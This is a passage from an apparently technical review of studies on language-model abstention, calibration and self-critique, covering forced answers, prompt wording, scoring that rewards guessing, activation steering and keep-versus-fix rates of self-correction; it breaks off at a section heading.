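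| Cautious prompt | 32.1 | 25.2 | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| Self-critical prompt | 25.4 | 17.5 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| Critique with strict gate | 38.5 | 11.6 | 3.32 | 1.72 |
| Model verifies its own answer | 5.8 | 7.7 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Re-asking with "I don't know" added | 9.3 | 20.1 | 0.46 | 1.48 |

The studies used different models and questions, so it's better to compare each method with its own chance baseline than with the other methods. Self-questioning and re-asking both did at least three times better than chance. The self-critical prompt did only slightly better than chance, and the strict gate did worse. So a model may abstain far more after a critique without getting much better at choosing when to abstain.

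### Permission to abstain and the answer format

Models almost always answer when the format excludes abstention. When Şenol's test required an answer, 99.4% of replies contained exactly one answer label. The same models withheld an answer on 12.3% of the questions when the self-questioning method allowed it. GPT-4.1 mini's abstention rate rose from zero to 57% when Okutomi replaced the prompt that forced an answer with a cautious one.

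But listing an option to abstain isn't always enough, as the 32 "I don't know" replies in *Second Guess* show. *Second Guess* told models to output only the letter of the correct option, and ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence for them to complete with that letter. "I don't know" was on the list, but it is an odd reply to a request for the correct option. Moon found the opposite effect when one added line limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The wording around the option may therefore matter as much as including it.

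In the IBM study of contested opinions, the prompt asked for a final choice and had no step for deciding whether to abstain. This could also help explain why reflection barely changed how neutral the models were.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* includes a small test of two prompts. The standard prompt let models say that they couldn't determine the answer. The other also told them to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, compare it with the supplied passages, and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Each model gave 72 replies to nine questions under each prompt.

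With the check, Nemotron's abstentions rose from 2 to 13 and its wrong answers fell from 39 to 25. It lost only two right answers. Qwen3-4B's abstentions fell from 21 to 13 and its wrong answers rose from 12 to 27, though some of its new answers may have replaced unreadable replies, which fell from 12 to none. The models checked outside evidence, so this wasn't self-critique, and nine questions are too few for a firm conclusion. But the results suggest that the same check, with the same permission to abstain, can make one model abstain more and another abstain less.

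### How sure the earlier reply sounds

The main experiment in that study tested whether the tone of an earlier turn affects abstention. Four open models first answered difficult research questions without evidence. The researchers kept the questions each model got wrong and later put its wrong answer back into the conversation. Some versions presented it as the assistant's own confident reply ("The answer is...") or as a tentative guess. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it.

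In one condition, the models also received passages that were probably on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one. Abstaining was usually sensible here. The confident assistant reply cut Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points, compared with giving it the same passages and no earlier answer. The rate fell by 6.7 points in both gpt-oss and Qwen3.5, though the Qwen3.5 result could be chance. Nemotron almost never abstained, so its rate couldn't fall much.

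Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. With the confident reply added, it still abstained on 190 of them, but it adopted that reply's wrong answer on 160 and gave another wrong answer on 31. The other two replies failed. None of the abstentions became a right answer, which isn't surprising because the researchers had chosen questions that Gemma got wrong and the passages did not contain the answer. The result shows that a confident earlier turn can replace sensible abstentions with wrong answers, but not how often it would produce wrong answers on ordinary questions.

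The version with an insisting user instead raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41.3 points. The researchers caution that this version changed both the speaker and the wording, so they can't tell which one mattered.

The confident and tentative assistant replies give a cleaner comparison because the speaker stays the same. All four models repeated the wrong answer more often after the confident version, by 19 to 25 percentage points. With the same passages, Gemma repeated it in 50.0% of replies after the confident version and 30.9% after the tentative one. In separate runs with search tools, the researchers gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron the same tentative sentence from either the user or the assistant. Averaged over the two models, the speaker made no difference to how often they adopted the wrong answer. Wording therefore seems to matter more consistently than the speaker, although both comparisons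 measured how often models repeated the wrong answer, not how often they abstained.

A confident draft may likewise make the model less likely to abstain in a self-critique. By the same logic, the model might be less likely to give up a firm "This cannot be determined" than a tentative "I'm not sure", but the experiment didn't test this because the earlier turn always contained an answer.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

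Models may also tend to answer because developers evaluate them with tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, the best strategy is never to abstain, however unsure the model is. For example, a model that has no idea when someone's birthday is has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know".

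This helps explain how o4-mini could score higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making far more errors. Developers who train or select models by such scores will favour guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test knowledge and reasoning, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale, but an abstention could still score below a fair answer that contained invented details.

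The argument shows what the best strategy is, but it doesn't measure how much these tests have changed any particular model. It also can't explain the differences between prompts on its own, since GPT-4.1 mini had the same training whether it answered every question or abstained on 57% of them. Scoring more plausibly sets the default, so that models answer unless something in the prompt makes abstaining acceptable. A review that ends by asking for the correct answer looks much like another exam question, so models may treat it as one. If so, stating a penalty for wrong answers might change what they do.

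Scoring also affects whether developers adopt methods that encourage abstention. If abstentions earn nothing, self-questioning lowers the TruthfulQA score by 8.2 points, re-asking by 9.3, and Okutomi's self-critical prompt by 25.4. All three would look like failures, even though each reduced errors. Okutomi found that whether the self-critical prompt beat the forced one depended on the penalty for abstaining. The study's main score treats an abstention as a forecast of 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25. With that penalty, the self-critical prompt had a slightly lower average loss. When Okutomi raised the penalty to 0.40, the forced prompt did better.

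## Are the answers that replace an abstention correct?

Answers that replace an abstention tend to be more accurate than guesses but less accurate than answers the model gave without abstaining first. In the most direct test, three models answered "Unknown" to some true-or-false problems and then had to choose true or false. They got about 66% of these problems right, compared with about 91% of the problems they had answered the first time. But every problem in that test had an answer. If some questions have none, the replacement answers can easily be wrong more often than right.

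The experiments on this step either required an answer or allowed an abstention. They show how often the withheld answers are correct, but not how much a critique would improve them, because none had a model critique its abstention.

### From "Unknown" to true or false

Ling and colleagues gave 1,000 logic problems, 500 from FLD and 500 from FOLIO, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each problem lists some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false. The FLD problems are artificial and take up to 20 steps to solve. The FOLIO problems use ordinary language and need shorter chains of reasoning. Half of the conclusions in each set are true, so guessing gets 50% right.

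The models answered every problem twice, once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with "Unknown" added. Whenever a model chose "Unknown", the researchers replied in the same conversation and required it to choose true or false. Averaged over the three models, the results for 1,000 problems come to roughly these numbers:

| | Only true or false | "Unknown" added | After the follow-up |
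|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 794 | 595 | 823 |
| Wrong | 206 | 60 | 177 |
| Abstained | 0 | 345 | 0 |
| Accuracy among given answers | 79.4% | 90.8% | 82.3% |

The "Unknown" option lowered the share of right answers by about 20 percentage points. It removed 1.4 right answers for each wrong one, while abstaining at random would have removed 3.9. So the models abstained mostly where they were weak, but they also withheld many answers they could have got right.

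The follow-up added 228 right answers and 117 wrong ones, which nearly tripled the number of errors. This raises the score only if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.9 times the credit for a right answer. With 1 point per right answer and a penalty of 3 points per error, the added answers would lower the score by 123 points.

#### Does 66% mean that the models knew a third of the answers?

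The earlier estimate that the models knew about 32% of these answers assumes that they guessed the rest at random, but other explanations fit the same accuracy. A model might know none of the answers for certain but favor the right one two times out of three. Or it might be confidently wrong on some problems, in which case it must have known more than 32% of the others.

If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a good enough self-critique could replace abstentions only where the model knows the answer, adding about 110 right answers and no errors. This isn't possible if the model only leans slightly towards the right answer on every problem, because there are no known answers to separate from the guesses.

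Accuracy after the follow-up varied widely across the six combinations of model and problem set, from 52.5% to 83.4%, which corresponds to knowing between 5% and 67% of the answers. GPT-5.4-nano on FLD had the lowest accuracy. It abstained on 69.4% of those problems, and its converted answers were no better than chance. That combination produced a third of all abstentions in the test. If the 66% average counts every abstention equally, the other five combinations must have averaged about 73%.

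In the worst combination, converting abstentions into answers is worthwhile only if an error does less than 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In the best combination, that limit rises to 5 times. A developer would therefore have to measure the limit for their own model and task.

### What did the follow-up contribute?

The follow-up told the model to pay more attention and avoid mistakes, assured it that the problem could be solved by reasoning, and removed the option to abstain. Only the request for more care resembles a critique. The assurance gave the model outside information, namely that "Unknown" was wrong. A user who doesn't know whether a question has an answer couldn't honestly give that assurance.

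A rough comparison suggests that the models would have reached most of this accuracy without the follow-up. When they could answer only true or false from the start, they got 794 of 1,000 problems right. If they were equally accurate in both settings on the 655 problems they chose to answer when "Unknown" was available, they got about 199 of the other 345 right (58%) when limited to true or false. The same calculation gives between 55% and 60% for each of the six combinations.

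On that estimate, the follow-up raised accuracy on these problems from 58% to 66%. The 8-point gain could come from more care, seeing the earlier reasoning, the assurance, or a second attempt. The gain could also be smaller. If the models had been right on 88% of the other 655 problems in the first run instead of 91%, their accuracy on these problems would have started at 63%.

Simply repeating the question would have helped to separate these effects. Ling and colleagues did repeat the problems on which the models had abstained, with "Unknown" still available, but recorded only whether the models abstained again, not whether any new answers were right.

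#### How far the result extends

Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option causes the abstentions, whatever it is called. But the FLD prompt still asked whether each conclusion was true, false or undetermined, and the FOLIO prompt also mentioned uncertainty. The random word was therefore the only label left for an undetermined or uncertain conclusion. A meaningless option might have had much less effect.

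The same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points across four sets of ordinary four-choice questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning. No model abstained on more than 7.4% of any set. Recoverable abstentions may therefore be common only on problems where "undetermined" is a natural answer.

These abstentions may also be less common in stronger models. In Google's Gemma 4 family, training to follow instructions increased them in the two smallest models but hardly changed them in the two largest. The exact rates for the three main models are uncertain. A partner company supplied access to those models on its own hardware, and Ling and colleagues warn that these versions perform very differently from the public ones.

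### Do the models know why they abstained?

Ling and colleagues offered models two explanations for their abstentions, either that they couldn't work out the answer or that the question had none. The models attributed at least 94.6% of their abstentions to insufficient information, which suggests that they can't reliably tell the two cases apart. A review would need that distinction to convert only the abstentions on answerable questions.

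This may reflect consistency more than poor insight. A model that called a conclusion undetermined had already implied that the facts were insufficient, so choosing the other explanation would have contradicted its reply. Neither explanation allowed for ordinary doubt, such as having a likely answer but not being sure of it.

The explanation is little help in identifying which abstentions to convert into answers. Even if the models gave it every time on unanswerable problems, the rate would be at most 5.4 points higher than on answerable ones. Abstention itself is a better sign that a problem is unanswerable. On 600 further problems where "Unknown" was the right answer, the models chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the answerable problems.

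#### Was the right answer already in the reasoning?

Each model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a label. Ling and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether that reasoning supported true, false or neither. When the models abstained, their reasoning supported the right answer 40.6% of the time and the opposite answer 37.4% of the time. Reasoning that favoured a side was therefore right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the 40.6% figure is not good evidence that the models had often solved the problem before abstaining.

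On the same problems, the reasoning written without the "Unknown" option did slightly better, at 58%. This suggests that the option can affect the reasoning as well as the final label. In one FLD example, GPT-5.4-nano completed a chain of five facts and correctly answered "True" without the "Unknown" option. With the option, it stopped at an intermediate step that no fact directly stated and did not try to derive it.

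The method can also credit reasoning too generously. In another example, the conclusion to be judged was that Jack is an iPhone, and the right label was "False". GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises don't force Jack to be an iPhone, then abstained. The judging model and the researchers both counted this as support for "False". But failing to prove that Jack is an iPhone doesn't prove that he isn't one. The full argument is that the other premises show Jack is human, and "either a human or a phone" rules out being both, so he can't be an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano never completed that argument, so its reasoning fits the abstention better than the right answer.

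The follow-up results are therefore better evidence that some of these abstentions were unnecessary than the reasoning is. If a model only reread its earlier reasoning and picked the answer it supports more, it would do little better than guessing on these problems.

### How good are withheld factual answers?

Logic problems supply all the facts a model needs. For questions that depend on memory, the best evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They converted 1,000 SimpleQA questions to multiple choice, with four options each.

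The models had to answer in the first phase but could abstain in the second by choosing a fifth option. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%, so 69% of the answers it gave were right. If it was equally accurate in both phases on the questions it answered in the second, then in the first phase it must have been right on about 60% of the questions it later abstained on. The supplement has the data to do the same calculation for two other models.

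| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when allowed | Right among given answers | Estimated accuracy on withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 58.7% |

The table uses the published shares of right, wrong and abstained replies, but some figures in the supplement conflict with them. The supplement lists Qwen's accuracy on the questions it answered as 73.1%, which would lower its estimated accuracy on the questions it abstained on to about 56%. It lists DeepSeek's coverage as 83%, although the shares of right and wrong replies add up to only 18%. Depending on which figures are right, Gemma 3 27B abstained on either 27% of the questions, with about 50% accuracy on them, or 31%, with about 43% accuracy.

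Among these four models, the more a model abstained, the more accurate it was on the questions it had declined to answer. DeepSeek abstained on so many that they were nearly representative of the whole test, so its accuracy on them was close to its overall accuracy. Gemma abstained on fewer, and they were harder for it. If a warning makes a model abstain on easy questions, converting those abstentions into answers will therefore look productive, because many of the answers will be right. Without such a warning, converted abstentions may be correct much less often.

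#### How reliable are these estimates?

The estimates assume that the models did equally well on the questions they answered whether or not they could abstain, which is only approximately true. GPT-4o's favoured answer stayed the same from the first phase to the second in 82% of cases. The other three models' favoured answers changed on about a quarter to a third of the questions they abstained on. If GPT-4o had been right in the first phase on 75% of the questions it later answered, rather than 69%, its accuracy on the questions it abstained on would have been 55%.

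The four-option format also makes it hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from knowledge rather than guessing. One wrong option on each question is unrelated to the right one, such as "Golden Gate" on a question about who received an engineering award. If GPT-4o guessed among all four options when it didn't know, 59.5% accuracy would mean that it knew about 46% of the withheld answers. If it could always rule out two options first, it would have known only 19%.

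Short-answer questions avoid most of this problem because lucky guesses are rare. In Moon's tests, small open models abstained on 91% of such questions when the prompt named "I abstain" as a possible reply. When they had to answer, the 12 versions got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. Since they had abstained on nearly all the questions, their accuracy on those must have been close to this range. That is lower than the 66% on logic problems, but a larger share of the correct answers probably came from knowledge. Even so, these answers would have lost points overall under Moon's scoring rule, under which answering gains points only if accuracy is above 75%.

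#### Why weren't the withheld questions much harder?

For the three models in the table above, estimated accuracy on the withheld questions was only about 10 to 13 points below accuracy on the answered ones. The study's other results help explain why. Before offering the option to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues measured each model's token-probability confidence, which predicted abstention better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. A 10-point rise in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

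But this confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75 on the test questions across the four models. A model that decides by such a signal will withhold many right answers and give many wrong ones. The researchers also searched Gemma's internal activity for other signs that an answer was right, but found none that helped predict abstention once they had accounted for the model's confidence.

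The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's confidence changes how often it abstains. The researchers compared Gemma's internal activity on high- and low-confidence questions, then added the difference to its activity while it answered 500 new questions. This technique, called activation steering, can push a model towards higher or lower confidence. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

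As Gemma answered more questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its original answers stayed as accurate as before, the added ones were right about 51% of the time. Gemma had received no new facts and no request to reconsider. The experiment shows that raising a model's confidence is enough to make it answer, and that the added answers can be less accurate than the ones it would have given anyway.

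In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more, but the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by only about 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. Raising the threshold removed right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, so many of the abstentions again replaced answers that would have been right.

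### When no answer is right

All of these calculations used questions with a right answer. If a question has none, replacing an abstention with an answer can only make the response worse. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to measure how often models abstain on such questions. It combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal views. Others concern events after the model's training, omit necessary facts or leave the user's intention unclear.

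The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with unknown answers, but abstention was close to zero on a set of medical questions that lacked information. The average abstention rate on these questions barely changed between versions of Llama with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

#### Training to reason made models commit more

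AbstentionBench includes two comparisons especially relevant to self-critique. It compares Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B with versions that had extra training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. On average, this training reduced appropriate abstention by 24%. It also fell in mathematics and science, where the training made the models better at answerable questions. When a problem lacked a necessary number, these models often made one up.

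Longer reasoning didn't fix this. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at different lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, and then made it give a final response. With longer reasoning, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed the same in one dataset and fell in another. DeepSeek's model followed the same trend, while o1's results were mixed.

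s1.1's developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and recheck its work, so it does something close to self-critique before every answer. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but gave a definite final answer anyway. Nobody asked it to review an abstention, and results from two early-2025 models can't show how current models behave. But they show that a model can examine its work at length and still give a definite answer when it should not.

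Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in other tests of reasoning models on unsolvable mathematics problems. The models' internal activity contained information about whether a problem was solvable, but the models failed to abstain. A critique that used this information might prevent some abstentions from turning into wrong answers, but an ordinary request for a review may not bring it out.

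#### Removing the right option

Kim and Jung (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*. They took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options and removed the correct option from each, leaving only wrong options. The prompt told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and said they would gain 4 points for a right answer and lose 1 point for a wrong one.

When the right option was missing, GPT-5 still chose a wrong one 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time. Across the nine models, the rate ranged from 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash to 52.2% for GPT-4.1 nano. Lack of mathematical ability explains little of this in the strongest models. GPT-5 chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time even on questions it had always answered correctly when the right option was present, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time.

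The scoring gave the models some reason to guess, since answering raises the expected score if the answer has more than a 20% chance of being right. But doubling the penalty for wrong answers, which raises that threshold to 33%, hardly changed their behaviour. The instructions mattered more. When Kim and Jung stated the penalty but didn't mention that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it could solve rose from 9.1% to 31.2%.

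The models made these errors in their first replies, but their abstentions were all correct. GPT-5 abstained on 88.4% of the altered questions, and a follow-up that required it to choose an option would have turned each of those abstentions into an error.

### How unanswerable questions change the odds

Most collections of real questions contain both answerable and unanswerable ones. Let *u* be the share of abstentions that concern unanswerable questions. If a follow-up turns every abstention into an answer, and 66% of the answers to answerable questions are right, the accuracy of the converted answers is 0.66 × (1 − *u*). This falls below 50% once *u* exceeds about 24%.

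That can happen even when unanswerable questions are uncommon, because a reasonably careful model abstains on them more often. Ling and colleagues measured abstention rates of 85.1% on unanswerable problems and 34.5% on answerable ones. Those rates give the following results for different mixes of the two.

| Unanswerable share of all questions | Unanswerable share of abstentions (*u*) | Accuracy of converted answers | Conversion pays if an error costs less than |
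|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 66% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 11% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 22% | 52% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 45% | 36% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 71% | 19% | 0.23 |

The last column gives the penalty for an error as a multiple of the credit for a right answer. At these rates, when more than about one question in nine is unanswerable, most converted answers are wrong. Converting all of a model's abstentions does more harm when the model is better at abstaining on unanswerable questions.

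This calculation assumes that the follow-up requires an answer every time, as it did for Ling and colleagues. A review that lets the model keep its abstention could produce more accurate answers if it converts a smaller share of the abstentions on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Suppose a quarter of the questions are unanswerable, and a review keeps 80% of the abstentions on them while converting all the others. The converted answers would then be 57% accurate instead of 36%. If the review converted the same share of both kinds, accuracy would still be 36%, however small that share.

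## Can a model's critique tell a right answer from a wrong one?

Models judge their own answers well on some tasks where they can check each step, but often do little better than chance when they have nothing to check against. This limits how well self-critique can turn abstentions into correct answers. In many cases where a model abstains, it has a candidate answer that it would give if it had to choose. Suppose half of these candidates are right, and the model gives the ones its critique approves. If the critique approves 80% of the right candidates and 80% of the wrong ones, only half of the answers given will be right. If it still approves 80% of the right candidates but only 20% of the wrong ones, 80% of the answers given will be right.

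In the experiments on this question, models reviewed answers they had already given, never abstentions. The results therefore show how well models judge answers, but not how well they turn an abstention into an answer.

### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe a review with two rates. The keep rate is the chance that a right answer is still right afterwards, and the fix rate is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Together they determine the result:

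accuracy after review = initial accuracy × keep rate + initial error rate × fix rate

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and when it reviews its answers, it keeps 95% of the right ones and fixes 15% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy after the review would be 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79, a small loss. The model rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one, but it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same two rates, the review would raise accuracy only if the model started below 75%.

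The formula assumes that the model answers every question. A third term can cover abstentions, though this is an extension and not part of Yang and colleagues' work:

share right after review = share right × keep rate + share wrong × fix rate + share abstained × share converted × accuracy of conversions

In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the model started with 640 right answers, 160 wrong ones and 200 abstentions. The critique converted 60% of the abstentions, and 58.3% of the new answers were right. That example assumed that the critique left existing answers alone. If it instead keeps 95% of the right answers and fixes 15% of the wrong ones, the share right is 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.583 = 0.702. The model ends with 702 right answers instead of 710 and, if every spoiled answer becomes a wrong one, 218 wrong answers instead of 210. If a right answer gains one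 point and a wrong answer loses one, the critique now adds 4 points instead of 20. A developer could avoid this loss by sending only the abstentions for review.

### How much do the two rates vary?

Yang and colleagues measured how often 11 models from 2024 kept their right answers and fixed their wrong ones on six benchmarks. Keep rates ranged from 76% to 99.9%, and fix rates from below 1% to 59%. A high fix rate did not guarantee higher accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 53% of its errors on CommonsenseQA but kept only 82% of its right answers, so its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 77.4%. Qwen2.5-72B fixed a smaller share of its errors on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but kept 94% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 75.9%.

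Changing the wording of the review prompt can improve one rate while worsening the other. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B three follow-up prompts on three benchmarks, where its initial accuracy averaged 65.2%. The last column applies the formula to each benchmark and averages the results.

| Follow-up prompt | Right answers kept | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 91% | 29% | 69.0% |
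| Tells the model it is probably right | 96% | 15% | 67.2% |
| Asks "Are you sure?" and to reconsider | 68% | 49% | 61.5% |

The last prompt fixed the most errors but produced the lowest accuracy. Its wording also expressed doubt, which the model may have treated as a sign that its answer was wrong.

BoolQ can separate a model's judgement from a general tendency to change its answers, because changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always fixes it. A model that changed answers at random would change right and wrong ones equally often. When the prompt repeated the question, Llama changed 14% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", it changed 45% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. As a signal that the first answer was wrong, a change has an AUROC of about 0.58 with either prompt, so "Are you sure?" made Llama change far more answers but hardly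 improved its choice of which ones to change.

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found a more extreme case. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether 250 arguments were logically valid, then told it to think again carefully. It changed 98% of its wrong answers, but also 83% of its right ones. Its initial accuracy was between 62% and 70%, so these rates imply an accuracy of 41% to 48% after the review, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC is again about 0.58. GPT-4o changed only 18% of its answers on the same task, so this behaviour varies a lot between models.

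#### Finding an error and fixing it

Asking for a review only after seeing a wrong answer gives a misleading impression of a model like GPT-4 Turbo. Studies that review only errors have the same problem. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected the errors that three older models made on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When asked whether each solution was correct, GPT-3.5 labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions incorrect. We can't tell whether this reflects good judgement or a habit of calling solutions incorrect, because the test included no right answers.

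The study shows that recognising an error and fixing it are different skills. GPT-3.5 fixed only 45 of its errors when asked to check and correct its solution. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 errors but fixed 43, so it must have fixed many by solving the problem again without identifying a mistake. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three, fixed 5 of its 30 errors. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix, but 30 errors are too few to establish this.

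Training can improve a model's judgement of its own answers. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on examples of reviews in which the first answer was wrong. On BoolQ, the model then changed about 99% of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. When they added examples of right answers to keep, it changed 58% of its wrong answers and only 16% of its right ones, and the review raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%.

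### Why early self-correction seemed to work

Several early studies reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the answer key to stop the review once the model was right. The model therefore keeps every right answer, a keep rate of 100%, and its accuracy cannot fall. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* compared reviews with and without the answer key. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one review without it. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews without the key.

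Even the gain with the answer key is weak evidence of the model's judgement. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, and the model had up to two more attempts. Picking at random from the remaining options would fix half of the errors and add about 12 points, compared with the 14 points GPT-3.5 gained.

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, had Google's PaLM-2 models label their own answers as correct or incorrect. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would be right half the time. On maths problems from GSM8K, larger models did better than smaller ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, models of every size scored close to chance. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned a misconception will apply it again when judging its answer, whereas a second look can reveal a slip in arithmetic. They deliberately made the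 test hard by choosing wrong answers that the models gave often and were therefore likely to judge correct.

They also sampled many answers to each question and treated the model as uncertain when its two most common answers were almost equally frequent. Its critiques were less accurate when it was less certain. If a model abstains mainly when it is uncertain, its critiques will tend to be worst on the questions it abstains on. Keep and fix rates from answered questions may therefore overstate how much a critique could help with abstentions.

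### Do reasoning models judge themselves better?

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often recheck their work unprompted. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), between 22% and 35% of their self-corrections began without any explicit sign of an error, which rarely happened in standard models. Such corrections can catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, but in some cases the models second-guessed reasoning that was already right.

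Most rechecking leaves the answer unchanged. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find each possible answer in the reasoning, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers confirmed the earlier one. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of reflections.

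A model should confirm an answer that is right, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show poor judgement. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Kang and colleagues then tried to teach models to reflect better. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on examples of reasoning, varying the share that included a successful correction from 0% to 100%. Changing the share made no clear difference. After a wrong answer, the next answer the models considered was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Training on text with more reflection improved accuracy, but almost entirely because the first answer was right more often.

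These reflections were part of the model's reasoning, so asking for a separate review might work differently. But a reasoning model that abstains has often rechecked its work already, so a further critique may turn up less. In October 2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* still described self-correction as limited without outside feedback.

### Reviews help most when the first answer is usually wrong

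Whether a review helps depends on how often the model is already right, since a review can't make an always-wrong model worse or an always-right one better. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) tested at what accuracy review stops helping and starts to hurt, using a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model wrote several independent answers to a question, critiqued each one, and then gave a final answer after seeing all the answers and critiques. A comparison condition left out the critiques.

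On HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts, the critiques lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 76.2%. The researchers then grouped the questions by how many of the model's first answers were right. To get enough wrong answers, they added some the model had given to slightly altered questions. The critiques stopped helping once about 50% of the first answers to hard questions were right, 30% for medium questions and 20% for easy ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by one of the three researchers, reprints this experiment with the same data, so it isn't evidence about newer models.

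On TruthfulQA, the critiques improved the answers, even though PaLM-2's critiques had been close to guessing on the same benchmark. Both results can be true if most of the first answers repeat a misconception, because moving away from them then tends to help even when the model can't tell which ones are wrong. GPT-3.5 was less likely to follow the majority of its first answers when it had critiqued them.

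A model's accuracy can rise even when it is very poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. It first got 22 right. After critiquing and revising its answers, it kept only 5 of those but corrected 22 of the other 178, so its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%.

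#### What this means for abstentions

A review may make a model's candidate answers more accurate and still be a bad way to replace abstentions with answers. Suppose a model abstains on questions where 20% of its candidate answers are right, and a review would keep 90% of the right candidates and fix 20% of the wrong ones. The review raises the candidates' accuracy from 20% to 34%, but the model had been abstaining instead of giving the wrong ones. If it now answers every question, 66% of its new answers are wrong. Abstaining scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about half the points that a right answer earns.

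Candidates can also be mostly right. On the logic problems, 66% of the forced answers were correct, which is above all three turning points for GPT-3.5. If the same pattern held, asking for the model's best answer would work better than asking it to critique that answer first. Nobody has tested this on abstentions, and the turning points come from one old model on one benchmark. Developers also can't simply look up how often the candidates are right. Li and colleagues tried having GPT-4 estimate this, but the results were unsatisfactory. They suggest measuring how closely repeated answers agree, and using reflection mainly when agreement is low.

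### When a model can check the answer

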